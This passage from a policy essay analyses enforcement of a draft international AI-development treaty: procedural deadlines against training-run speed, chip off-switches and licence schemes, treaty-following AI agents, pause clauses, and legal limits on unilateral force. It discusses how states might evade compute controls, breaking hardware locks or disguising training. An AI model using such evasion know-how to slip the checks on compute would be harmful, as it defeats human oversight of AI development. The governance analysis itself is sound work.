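4. Provisional measures end after 90 days, or earlier if the Technical Body finds that the Party has corrected the problem. The Technical Body may renew them only on new evidence or if the Party has refused access to inspectors.
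5. If the Executive Council adopts no decision on the finding, the provisional measures run their course. The deadlock is not a determination of breach and does not permit any measure in Annex B.
6. A Party may challenge the validity of a finding before the arbitral panel within five days. The panel shall rule within thirty days, and the provisional measures remain in effect until it does.
7. Inspectors, experts and arbitrators stay in office until their successors take over. If the Executive Council leaves a post vacant for thirty days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration shall fill it.

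The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, already helps appoint arbitrators when the parties cannot agree. Paragraph 7 would have prevented the vacancies at the WTO, and paragraph 6 gives somebody the authority that nobody had when the United States, and later the Europeans, invoked snapback.

A state can still deny that any of this binds it, as Russia and China did over Iran, so it matters who carries out each measure. The United States could suspend chip sales to China without Chinese help. China makes fewer advanced chips that American companies need, so it would have to withhold something else, perhaps the rare-earth metals it sells to chipmakers and other manufacturers. Additional inspections would require the accused government to let inspectors in, and penalising a refusal would not give them access.

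## Fitting the procedure to the speed of AI development

Resolution 1441 gave Iraq thirty days to declare its weapons programmes and the inspectors forty-five days to start work. The inspectors had to update the Security Council sixty days after starting, so up to 105 days could pass between the vote and the first update. It came on day 80, 27 January 2003. Under snapback, sanctions return thirty days after the notification. These periods were tolerable because a state needs months or years to build missiles or an enrichment plant, and the buildings are still there when inspectors arrive. A training run can finish in days, and it produces a file that anyone with access can copy and carry away.

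The MIRI draft agreement has much shorter deadlines. A government must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other states may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions.

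However, the draft sets no deadline for the Executive Council's own decision, and Resolution 1441 has the same gap. If the council agreed as soon as the five days ran out, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. A state with credible information could also request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, and inspectors could then enter 24 hours after the council's decision.

### Which runs would finish first

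Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 chip runs at half its top speed, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds. The table shows how much of the run would be complete at three points if someone raised the alarm as it began.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Done after 24 hours | Done after 6 days | Done after 30 days |
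|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.9% | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 9% | 51% | Finished |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 86% | Finished | Finished |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Finished | Finished | Finished |

Inspectors who entered on the sixth day would catch the 1,000-chip run about halfway through, but the 10,000-chip run would have ended almost five days earlier. Even if a state requested an inspection immediately, the United States and China would have only four hours to reach consensus in time to catch the 10,000-chip run. With a thirty-day procedure like snapback, any cluster of more than about 390 chips would finish its run before the procedure ended.

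These times are rough. Scher and colleagues call running chips at half their top speed realistic but optimistic, and newer chips are faster than the H100. More importantly, 10²⁴ FLOP is only the size of the smallest prohibited run. Training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 H100s for six days.

MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level it considered dangerous with the methods of 2025, which gives the council time to act after a state has crossed it. If a state needed 10²⁶ FLOP to build something dangerous, the computation would take about four months with 10,000 chips and twelve days with 100,000. Better training methods shorten that time every year.

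### Finding the chips before they run

Defenders of the draft can fairly reply to the table that the clusters that finish fastest are also the easiest to find. An undeclared cluster of more than sixteen H100s is already a breach, so inspectors do not have to wait for a training run. The draft also requires fourteen days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Large sites take time to build, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). If the procedure starts when chips go missing or a building goes up, even a slow council might act in time.

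This reply is weaker for a cluster of about 1,000 chips, because intelligence agencies might not find it and it could finish the smallest prohibited run in less than twelve days.

Early detection also doesn't help against a government that cheats openly. Most large clusters would sit in declared facilities with foreign inspectors inside. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in under three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a breakout would be quick because their proposal allows AI chips to remain. They write that a state might need a decade or more without the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips because they are beneficial, and relies on monitoring and the political will to enforce the agreement.

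A departing state could also break the agreement's limit before its notice period for withdrawal ends. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends four months, so that members could respond if a state outside the agreement began building a large data centre. Either period is far longer than a departing state would need to break the limit, so it has to stop training on its chips when the notice begins.

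No council can meet, hear both sides and vote within three hours. Stopping a run at a large site in that time requires inspectors with the power to order a pause, or chips that stop automatically.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews a licence

Engineers could build automaticity into the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. They would work as follows:

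1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a new random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls, and the chip's calculations fail.

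Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than one per cent of an H100. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably order it to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block a "stop" signal. Blocking a licence would only make the chip shut down sooner. Sanctions relief for Iran expired by default in the same way.

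Designers could make expiry less drastic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a chip's performance falls to one per cent of normal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a fixed budget of operations, which a trusted authority could refuse to renew.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips keep working through a network failure. But in three days 10,000 H100s could complete two and a half prohibited runs. To prevent even one run at a site with 100,000 chips, licences would have to expire in less than three hours, at which point a severed cable could shut down the site. Expiring licences therefore work better against stolen or smuggled chips, which a thief would want to use for months, than against a sudden breakout at a large site.

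Slower connections between chips might work better there. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. Operators could use such a site to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model across groups. The limit is in place before any dispute begins, so nobody has to send a signal or hold a vote. It may become less effective, however. Ansari notes that training methods that need little communication are advancing rapidly, and that startups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections.

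None of the stronger mechanisms is ready. Ansari considers built-in off-switches technically plausible but notes that they have no working prototypes, and expects such hardware to take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Scher and colleagues think adapting existing chips could be faster, taking one to two years if states were already tracking those chips. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies can suspend a customer's account.

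Whether a chip's location could be tracked was still in dispute in November 2026, even though tracking a chip is much simpler than disabling it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do it, while the industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called the proposed rules "potentially infeasible". An agreement signed soon would have to rely on people at the sites.

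### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can shut down the chips. Petrie's design does not specify who should sign, but Petrie suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. Several parties could share this power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that need signatures from a set number of parties, so that no government can impose excessive restrictions alone. Another proposal would let a large training run start only after every required party had signed. Ansari considers this speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a party does not respond.

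The number of signatures a licence requires works like a voting rule. If only the United States and China held keys, the system would have the same problem as a two-member council. Either government could shut down the other's chips by not signing if both signatures were required, while each could keep its own chips running, whatever it had done, if one were enough.

Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option that might deter withdrawal, mutual off-switches with which either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. They leave it out of their draft. The draft does allow for remote deactivation by the Executive Council if it cannot verify compliance, but the usual consensus rule would let the accused state block the decision.

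*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design in which all the approving states must sign any change to the rules on the chips. Each version of the rules expires after, for example, three months, and chips without a current version lock down. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. This stops a single state from threatening to force a lockdown, but with three approvers, any two could still threaten the third. If the threshold for an extension is low, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

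In the worst case they consider, a state breaks the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. A state that discovered cheating could respond at once, whereas with hardware locks it would first have to free its own chips. This is a serious objection to hardware enforcement, because the locks would hold back the states that had kept the agreement. Baker and colleagues also urge caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

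Drafters must settle questions for hardware that they can leave open in a treaty. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 without settling who would assess a breach or what would follow if it adopted nothing further. A chip whose licence has expired either runs or stops, so before manufacture the parties must agree whose signatures count, how many are needed, how long a licence lasts and what still works after expiry. In Petrie's main design, the keys that check signatures are built into the circuit, so adding an approver could mean replacing chips, unless the key holders divide the signing power among themselves.

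The chip cannot determine whether a state has cheated. A key holder can refuse to sign because of good evidence, bad evidence or an unrelated trade dispute, and the effect is the same. The parties would still need a procedure for deciding when a refusal is justified, and it would have to produce a decision before the licences expired.

### What a false alarm would cost

Automatic detection would produce many false alarms. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, in data centres where nobody was disguising the work. Suppose a site runs 1,000 permitted jobs and one forbidden training run, and the software is wrong about five per cent of each kind. It would flag about fifty permitted jobs and probably the forbidden one. If every alarm caused a shutdown, about 98 per cent of the shutdowns would be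 mistakes. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a state that disguises its work.

The cost of a mistaken shutdown depends on what is shut down and whether it can be restarted. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, 10,000 of them cost roughly $310 million. If they last four years, a week of idleness wastes about $1.5 million of that, plus whatever business the owner loses. Permanently disabling them wastes the full $310 million. Under some designs, a chip would blow its own fuses if its sensors registered tampering, without a human decision, so a faulty sensor could destroy a chip that nobody had tampered with.

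A national shutdown would be much worse than either, because hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on the same data centres. A government that expected its rival to control a shutdown switch would have a strong reason to keep unlicensed chips in reserve, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full shutdown for similar reasons, arguing that not every threat requires a complete halt and that a shutdown disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can slow a chip by degrees. An American bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a model or shut it down completely, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill covers models that cost at least $100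 million to train. An international body could copy the choice between throttling and shutdown more easily than the fines, which depend on a government's power over its own companies.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent some breaches instead of responding to them. States would design their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to start an unapproved training run or to leave chips out of a declaration. The restraint would take effect immediately, without an inspector, a report or a vote. It would also become more useful as agents did more of the work of developing AI.

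The idea has practical limits. Other governments would need proof that a state used the treaty-following agent and had not kept an unrestricted copy. Human engineers could still start the run themselves. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those that private companies deploy. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably feasible, with a few years of work, to make 2024's AI systems refuse to violate international agreements, but they warn that this may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

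An agent also needs an interpretation of the treaty. Checking a planned run against a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether research would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence requires judgement. An agent told in March 2003 to obey Resolution 1441 would have had to decide whether war needed a second Security Council decision, a question on which Goldsmith changed his mind.

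*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to settle how AI agents should interpret a treaty, applying the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or writing special rules with an arbitral body. An arbitral body is the safer choice, because otherwise each government could train its agents on its own lawyers' reading. But arbitrators take days or weeks, so the agent also needs a default rule for doubtful cases. The cautious default is to decline the action and refer the question to the arbitrators. That works for a large training run, which can wait, but less well for an agent defending a power grid during a cyberattack.

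### Temporary pauses and permanent measures

A drafter can combine speed with a second decision by treating reversible and irreversible steps differently. A pause in training can start at once and lapse unless someone confirms the suspicion. Destroying chips or permanently confiscating them can wait until the council has found a breach and voted for that measure.

The MIRI draft already contains a rule of this kind, though not for breaches. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The technical body can also order an open-ended pause to training runs that show worrying behaviour. But the draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so China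 or the United States could cancel a pause at one of its own sites. A pause needs protection from that veto to last long enough for inspectors to investigate.

The unequal harms that justify automatic provisional measures also justify pausing first. A pause also makes inspection easier, because inspectors may need weeks to establish what a cluster was computing but can tell within an hour or two whether a government has obeyed an order to stop. Refusing the order would itself be a breach. Other states could check a hidden site from outside, using infrared images to see whether a large data centre had gone cold.

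One reasonable objection is that a hostile government could use repeated alarms to keep a rival's data centres idle. The agreement therefore has to limit repeat orders and compensate operators for mistaken ones. Another is that a guilty state could obey a pause order, wait for it to lapse and start again. That is a weakness if inspectors learn nothing during the pause, but they would have had several days inside the site with the run stopped.

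Automatic consequences may also discourage the people who have to trigger them, as the IAEA's Board showed over North Korea in 1993. That episode is weaker evidence about inspectors, who do not vote and whose careers depend partly on accuracy. Still, an inspector would face similar pressure if one report could shut down a country's data centres. A light first response reduces that pressure, as does a rule that inspectors report only what they can measure, such as unaccounted-for chip-hours. Someone else should decide how to respond. Sensors that send their readings directly to the technical body would leave even less room for hesitation, but because they can give false alarms, a reading should be able to trigger an investigation but never a penalty.

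### Wording for a temporary pause

The provisional measures suggested earlier for Annex A, such as extra inspections and suspended approvals, would start seven days after a finding. By then a 1,000-chip run would be 60 per cent complete, so the procedure needs a faster step before these measures. This text assumes an enlarged Executive Council and a duty officer who can act for the Director-General at any hour.

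1. Inspectors who cannot account for the use of a declared cluster shall tell the Director-General within 30 minutes. They shall report what they have observed and shall not state whether the Party has committed a breach.
2. The Director-General shall decide within 30 minutes whether to order a pause. The Party shall stop all training at the cluster within one hour of the order. It may continue to run approved models if inspectors can confirm that no training is taking place.
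3. If there is credible evidence of an undeclared cluster, the Director-General may order the Party to cut the cluster's power within one hour and admit inspectors within 24 hours. The power shall stay off until they arrive.
4. A pause ends after seven days unless the Technical Body has sent the Executive Council a finding that the Party has probably committed a serious breach. In that case the pause continues until the provisional measures in Annex A take effect or the Executive Council rejects the finding.
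5. No member of the Executive Council may veto a pause. The Executive Council may end one early by a two-thirds vote, in which neither the Party concerned nor any Party that reported the matter shall take part.
6. The Director-General may not order another pause at the same cluster within 90 days without new evidence. If a pause ends without a finding, the Parties shall jointly compensate the operator for its direct costs.
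7. If a chip's licence expires because of a network failure or a disagreement among the approving Parties, the chip shall stop training but may continue to run approved models.
8. Neither a pause nor the expiry of a licence is a determination of breach. No one may permanently disable chips under this Agreement until the Executive Council has determined a breach and approved that measure in a separate two-thirds vote.

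Current chips cannot carry out paragraph 7, so until new ones exist, inspectors would have to enforce the difference between training and running a model. Paragraphs 1 and 2 allow two hours in total once inspectors lose track of a cluster. That is just short enough for a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs 2.8 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but too long for a site with 150,000, which would need less than two. At sites that large, the parties would have to install slow links between groups of chips before the agreement took effect.

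## Stating whether members may act alone

A clause that sends a breach back to the council governs what the council must do, but it doesn't settle whether a member that dislikes the outcome may act alone. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, treated these as separate questions in his speech after the vote on Resolution 1441, which appears in the United Nations' *U.S. Explanation of Vote*. He assured the Security Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", meaning wording that permits a response without openly providing for it. A few sentences later he warned that the resolution would not stop members from acting if the Council did not. Those members would be relying on rights, real or supposed, from outside the text.

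Justice Department lawyers held that the older resolutions gave "continuing authority to use force". When the war began, Britain told the Council that it had a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions, and the United States relied on the revival argument, according to an addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003).

An AI agreement would have no equivalent of Resolution 678, at least at first, but its members would have similar ways to justify acting alone. A government could claim self-defence under the UN Charter, suspend its obligations because another party had broken the agreement, or withdraw. The MIRI draft agreement covers self-defence and withdrawal at length and leaves suspension to general treaty law.

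### The same assurance in 1998

The Council had received a promise of "no automaticity" once before. Early in 1998 Iraq was restricting inspections and the United States threatened a large attack. Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and returned with a signed agreement on access, which the Council unanimously endorsed on 2 March in Resolution 1154. According to *Bypassing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999), members who spoke in the Council said the resolution's sponsors had assured them that it did not automatically authorise force. The next day Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, said that a material breach would end the ban on force that the ceasefire had created. In December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

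Pickering did not contradict the assurance, because it concerned only what Resolution 1154 authorised and he was relying on Resolution 678. The members who accepted a similar assurance in 2002 therefore had reason to ask for a sentence about the older resolutions as well.

Jules Lobel and Michael Ratner, two American lawyers, proposed three rules to close this opening: states should need the Council's explicit authorisation to use force, ambiguous authorisations should be read narrowly, and an authorisation should end with a permanent ceasefire unless the Council expressly extends it. They noted that the 1991 ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted its terms, not when it had complied with them, which suggests that compliance was not a condition for ending the authority to use force.

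Of Lobel and Ratner's arguments, the one for narrow reading bears most directly on treaty drafting. Negotiators sometimes choose vague words so that each side can later argue for its own interpretation. Lobel and Ratner hold that the Charter then favours the narrower interpretation unless there is clear evidence that the Council intended a broader one. If members were divided over the aim, they should debate it again before anyone uses force. Both points rest on the Charter's treatment of force as a last resort, which states should use for the international community's interests, not their own.

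Anthony D'Amato, another American lawyer, thought this unrealistic. He argued that politics and acquiescence interact too subtly in the Council for anyone to insist on "unambiguous authorization". He read the Council's mild condemnation of Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 as covert support for the attack. Lobel and Ratner answer that the Council has a duty to act or refuse to act, and that treating its silence as permission encourages it to do neither. D'Amato may be right about how governments behave, but under his approach even a condemnation can count as approval, so a state could hardly ever tell that it lacked permission.

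No law requires governments to follow Lobel and Ratner's presumption, as the events of 2003 showed. The parties to an AI agreement could include it by writing that the agreement gives no right to use force except where it expressly does so.

### Two routes to force in the MIRI draft

Once the Executive Council has confirmed a violation, Article XI(3) of the draft allows it to respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to recommending Protective Actions. These decisions need consensus, so an accused council member could block them.

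Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions without going through the council. There must be "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

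Every party already has this right, so a recommendation from the Executive Council adds nothing to it legally. The recommendation would resemble the second resolution that Britain sought in 2003, which was politically valuable but which the governments that went to war considered legally unnecessary.

The evidence also has to prove less than the wording suggests. Under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so credible evidence of such a run above 10²⁴ FLOP counts as credible evidence of that aim. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation. A state that secretly repeated that run would meet the definition even if it only intended to build a chatbot.

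The draft divides the judgements as follows.

| Question | Before the action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence credible? | The acting state decides | The Executive Council reviews |
| Is there an emergency that justifies skipping sanctions? | The acting state decides | The Executive Council reviews |
| Is the action necessary and proportionate? | The acting state decides | The Executive Council reviews |
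| How much harm to civilians can it avoid? | The acting state decides, "subject to mission requirements" | The Executive Council reviews |
| Has the threat ended? | Does not arise | The coalition certifies it, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the assets, or the acting state decides |

The draft sets no deadline or default rule for the review. It also sets no separate voting procedure, so the usual consensus presumably applies. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country outside the council, the council could not find the attack disproportionate unless the United States agreed. If Britain did the same, the United States and China could condemn the attack without Britain's agreement. The review would therefore mainly restrain parties without a seat on the council.

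Suppose instead that the United States attacked a site in China. China could block approval and the United States could block condemnation, so the council would reach no finding. Paragraph 8 forbids parties to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions that meet the article's requirements, but this promise depends on the parties agreeing that an attack met them. China would deny that this one did, and would then consider itself free to respond.

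A similar weakness affects certification that the threat has ended. The draft does not specify which part of the coalition certifies this. If the technical body does, each Executive Council member can veto its decision, so an attacking state with a seat could block the certification and keep its own operation going.

*Article XII*, a version of the provision on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also requires the council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. That would make an unfavourable review harder to suppress, but the article gives the conference no power to act on it. The African Union has a better rule for its Peace and Security Council, under which a member that is party to a conflict may present its case but must leave before the discussion and the decision.

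### Why MIRI wrote the threat into the text

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit. They made theirs explicit because they regard deterrence as essential to the agreement and think a government is less likely to cheat if it knows the consequences. Explicit wording also let them set limits. A state that takes Protective Actions may not annex territory or pursue regime change, and it must publicly state its targets, its purpose and its conditions for stopping.

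These limits have some value. The invasion of Iraq would have violated the ban on regime change regardless of the evidence about weapons. A published list of targets would also help the attacked government tell a raid on one data centre from the start of a general war, and other states could hold the attacker to it.

Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. That is true, but it doesn't justify giving the state permission. With the permission in Article XII, a government that attacked would have to defend only its assessment of the evidence, rather than a breach of the law.

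MIRI compares an explicit right to act alone with silence on the subject. Drafters could also explicitly grant a collective right or prohibit acting alone. Governments would know what to expect under either wording, and either could contain the same limits. The case for clear wording therefore does not show that each party should judge for itself.

Deterrence also requires reassuring states that comply, because a government has little reason to comply if it expects an attack either way. Under Article XII, a state that keeps the agreement still has to worry that a rival will misread its power consumption or believe a bad informant. It might respond by dispersing chips or building data centres underground, which would look like cheating. In 2003 the American and British governments believed they had credible evidence about Iraq's weapons, and a clause like Article XII would have let them attack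 sites that held no weapons.

### How states have used clauses like this

Purpose limits have a poor record, as the history in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow 2016) shows. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, a treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act "with the sole aim" of restoring the settlement the treaty created. In 1974, after a Greek-sponsored coup, Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. It occupied the northern third of the island, and its troops are still there.

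The Panama Canal treaties of 1977 let the United States protect the canal, but the United States promised not to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. In 1989 the United States sent 24,000 troops, defeated Panama's forces and seized the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, for trial in the United States. It cited the treaties among its justifications, which most legal commentators rejected, partly because the threat to the canal was small.

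Each intervention began with a right to protect something specific and ended with results its treaty had not provided for. Article XII has more detailed limits than either treaty, including an express ban on permanent occupation. But the acting state would still be the first to judge whether it had stayed within them.

The risk of escalation depends on the target. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States is a threat to attack a nuclear power. The state making the threat might not carry it out, or might start a much larger war by doing so. A threat against a weaker country is more believable and less dangerous to the attacker. Article XII gives every party the same right, but in practice the strongest states could use it most freely against the weakest.

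Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described responses that escalate from closer monitoring to sanctions and finally to destroying AI infrastructure. He cited the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but noted that nobody yet knew how effective they had been. Inspectors have since been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium. The MIRI draft also lists among its precedents the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after which no inspector worked there for almost four years. An attack can destroy the chips a government knows about while ending the access it needs to find the others.

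### Whether a treaty can authorise force against its own members

Schachter, in *The Right of States to Use Armed Force*, notes that self-defence and Security Council action are the Charter's only express exceptions to its ban on force. An AI treaty cannot simply add a third, because Article 103 of the Charter provides that members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other agreement. *The United Nations Charter and the Use of Force Against Iraq*, a 2002 statement by Burroughs, Weiss and colleagues that Lobel and Ratner joined, called the Charter "the highest treaty in the world". Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as *jus cogens*, a rule so fundamental that any treaty conflicting with it is void.

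Koplow, an American law professor, tried to get round this with consent. He was writing about a future treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, which he thought the leading states would never sign if one permanent member could veto its enforcement. His argument runs as follows:

1. Article 2(4) forbids force "against" a state's territorial integrity or political independence.
2. A state can consent to many things that others could not lawfully impose on it. It can cede territory, host foreign troops or merge into another country, as East Germany did in 1990.
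3. A state that joins the treaty consents in advance to force if it cheats.
4. Enforcement is then not truly "against" that state, even if a later government objects, because the earlier consent still holds.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Consent normally makes force lawful because the government wants the force when it is used, but here the government would be fighting back. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of international law, argued after the invasion of Panama that a treaty authorising such an attack would be void. Other critics deny that a state's power to dissolve itself lets it sign away its protection while it still exists. Koplow himself calls it "a close case".

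Even if he is right, his argument gives Article XII only limited support. He proposed that a new body without vetoes should authorise force by a special majority. A government might reasonably accept such a body's judgement and still refuse to let each of its rivals decide when to attack it.

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, made a similar proposal to the UN for atomic energy. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but he kept the decision with the Security Council. The MIRI draft instead keeps the veto in its council and lets individual states act outside the council.

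Some Protective Actions may fall short of force. If a state breaks an agreement, the states it has injured may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press it to comply. These must be proportionate, should be reversible where possible and cannot include force. Blocking payments for a data centre could qualify. Using software to physically destroy the centre's cooling system would be much harder to justify, since many governments would regard it as force.

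### Countries that never joined

Article XII also applies to states outside the agreement, which have not consented to its terms. Quincy Wright, an American lawyer, identified this problem during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States relied on approval from the Organization of American States to justify stopping Soviet ships. As Koplow recounts, Wright thought that approval might justify action against Cuba, which belonged to the organisation, but could not justify action against a non-member like the Soviet Union.

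Article XII obscures this by referring to both parties and non-parties acting "in violation of" the training limits. A country cannot violate a treaty it has not joined. If India stayed out and trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, it would exceed a limit that other states had agreed among themselves. India would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate either, and could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

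MIRI has a serious reason for including countries outside the treaty. If superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, a treaty that stopped only its members would fail. But the lawful way to use force against outsiders is through the Security Council, which can bind every UN member. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but the Council imposed those sanctions, so they do not support a right to act alone.

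This route may have a better chance than the Council's record suggests. An agreement led by the United States and China would begin with two of the five permanent members in favour. They would still need seven more votes, and Britain, France or Russia could block them.

Koplow suggests that the Security Council could endorse a new treaty body and its enforcement powers in advance. That would strengthen the body's legal position, but an open-ended endorsement could be hard to end, like Resolution 678, because any permanent member could veto its repeal. The endorsement should therefore follow Lobel and Ratner by stating exactly what force may be used for and expiring on a fixed date unless the Council renews it.

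### Self-defence before an attack

Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter and asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Some follow the Charter's wording and allow self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". Many others also accept force against an imminent attack, under a test from the *Caroline* case, a nineteenth-century dispute over a British raid on an American ship. The test requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". Very few accept force against more distant threats. Goldsmith, who approved the invasion of Iraq on other grounds, advised Blair that international law did not recognise a right that wide.

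A forbidden training run fits none of these views well. The government responsible may not intend to attack anybody. Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its makers too, which makes the danger more like a catastrophic accident than an armed attack. A government that acted alone might instead plead necessity, which excuses some unlawful acts against a grave and imminent peril. But the UN's International Law Commission excludes that plea where the act would break a *jus cogens* rule.

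A better argument for acting early is that the *Caroline* formula assumes a state can see an attack coming and still have time to stop it, and with superintelligence there might be no such moment. Some lawyers would therefore ask whether the state was acting at its last chance to prevent the harm. That test would be hard to dismiss if a government had strong evidence that a training run already under way would produce a system nobody could control.

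The MIRI draft does not require evidence of that kind. It sets its training limit below the level it treats as dangerous, so a state that has just crossed the limit has probably not reached the last point at which others could stop it. This safety margin weakens the claim that breaking the limit justifies immediate force.

Article 51 also requires states to report self-defence to the Security Council immediately, whereas Article XII requires only a public statement, which can wait until "security permits".

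Hathaway (2023) argues that increasingly broad American claims of self-defence have eroded the ban on force for other countries too. A treaty in which the United States and China accepted pre-emptive attacks on data centres would carry more weight than one president's claim, and other governments could cite it to justify bombing a rival's biology laboratory or missile factory.

### Suspension and withdrawal

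A party can also respond to cheating by suspending its own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives three remedies when a state materially breaches a treaty with several parties:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender or altogether.
- A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
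- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The Convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind.

None of these remedies permits force. Suspending an AI treaty frees a state from the treaty's rules, but not from the UN Charter's ban on force. The Justice Department blurred this distinction over Iraq when it analysed the ceasefire partly under treaty law, as though a breach could restore a right to fight. Lobel and Ratner had rejected similar reasoning in 1999. They argued that a material breach is an objective matter, so even a party to the ceasefire cannot establish one just by declaring it. An outside state has even less basis for declaring a ceasefire void when the parties to it have not.

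The third remedy would suit an AI treaty almost exactly. If China made a large forbidden training run, the United States could argue that this had radically changed its position, suspend the training limits and start a run too. The Convention would normally require it to give three months' notice, but it would surely claim the exception for cases of "special urgency". The United States has not ratified the Convention but treats many of its rules as customary law.

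Under the MIRI draft, suspension would also make the United States a target. The American run would exceed the limit without the technical body's approval, so other parties could presume that it was aimed at superintelligence and take Protective Actions against the United States. Two governments would then be racing, and each could cite the treaty to justify bombing the other.

A treaty's specific provisions on breach override Article 60, and Koplow suggests that parties to a disarmament treaty use such provisions to restrict suspension. An AI agreement could let parties suspend benefits, such as chip sales, but not the training limits. A government that fears its rival more than superintelligence would object to remaining bound while the rival moved ahead. Its objection is reasonable unless the agreement offers another effective way to stop the violation.

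That government could otherwise withdraw under Article XV, which lets a state leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so nobody else judges its reasons. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving, even though it would already have had to surrender or disable its large clusters.

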